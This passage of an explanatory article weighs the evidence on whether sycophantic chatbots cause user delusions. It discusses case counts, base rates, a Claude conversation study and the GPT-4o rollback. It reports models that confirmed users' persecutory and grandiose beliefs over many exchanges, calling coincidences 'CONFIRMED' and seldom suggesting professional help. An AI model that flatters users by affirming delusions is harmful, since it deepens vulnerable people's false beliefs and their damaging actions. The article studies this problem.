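The most alarming reports describe people who developed delusions while talking to a chatbot, for example that they had made a historic discovery or that a secret network was watching them. By early 2026, the Human Line Project, a support group for people affected, had collected about 300 cases. The simulations by Chandra and colleagues show how repeated agreement could produce such beliefs even in a careful reasoner, but they don't measure how often this happens.

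The 300 cases can't be turned into a rate. They are only the ones that someone recognised, connected to a chatbot and reported to one organisation, and nobody knows how many others there are. The number of people at risk is also uncertain, because it should presumably include only those who have long, personal conversations.

The cases also cannot show that chatbots cause delusions, because some people develop delusions for other reasons. If 20 in every 100,000 adults develop a psychotic illness each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, that would be 160,000 people among 800 million chatbot users, and many of them would probably discuss their new beliefs with the chatbot. A collection of 300 cases could come entirely from this group, or it could be a tiny fraction of the cases that chatbots are causing.

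Even a detailed case history may not show whether a chatbot caused a user's delusion. If a man talks to a chatbot for ten hours a day and then says he is a prophet, the conversations may have caused the delusion, or he may have talked for so long because he was already becoming delusional. The chatbot may also have worsened an existing illness or made one start sooner. Even if the conversations clearly did harm, the history wouldn't show whether preference optimisation, the system prompt or something else was responsible. Another possible cause is ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, which OpenAI says can sometimes make sycophancy worse.

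Conversation logs improve on case reports because they also include ordinary conversations. In one group of severe cases in the Claude study, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Over 30 to 50 exchanges, sometimes more, the model treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and seldom suggested professional help. In another group, it told users they really were prophets or divine beings. The researchers also describe about 50 cases in which users appeared to have adopted such beliefs and often acted on them, for instance by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Most of these users expressed no regret.

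These are counts of conversations, not people, and one person may have had many of them. The study examined each conversation separately, so it can't show what a user believed earlier. But it shows that a widely used model sometimes confirmed users' delusions, which is a fault even if they would have held those beliefs anyway.

The GPT-4o incident could provide better evidence about whether sycophantic models cause delusions, though only OpenAI has the logs needed to check. For a few days, a large number of people got a more sycophantic model for reasons unrelated to their mental health. If signs of delusion in the ChatGPT logs of people who were already regular users rose after 24 April and fell after the rollback, illness that was developing anyway would be a poor explanation. Finding no change would be only weak evidence against an effect, because four days may be too short for delusions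 to form.
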